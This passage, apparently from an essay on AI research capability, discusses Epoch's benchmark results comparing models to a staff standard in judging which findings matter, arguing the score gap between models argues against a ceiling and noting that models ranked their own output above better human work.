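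If these scores reflected a ceiling, the best models should have scored about the same, but they were far apart. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of the staff standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index. With a gap that size between models of the same generation, at least one of them is clearly not at a limit. Epoch's results also cover only one point in time. Scores that stayed just below the staff standard for several years, while computation and algorithms kept improving, would be evidence for a ceiling.

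The results also fit poorly with Moravec's rule. Judging which findings matter is a very recent skill in evolutionary terms, so by his reasoning it should be among the easier ones to automate. But researchers rarely write down how they do it, and no program can grade the result. Epoch also found that the models ranked their own output above better human work, so for now developers can't simply have models grade each other's output and train on what ranks highest.
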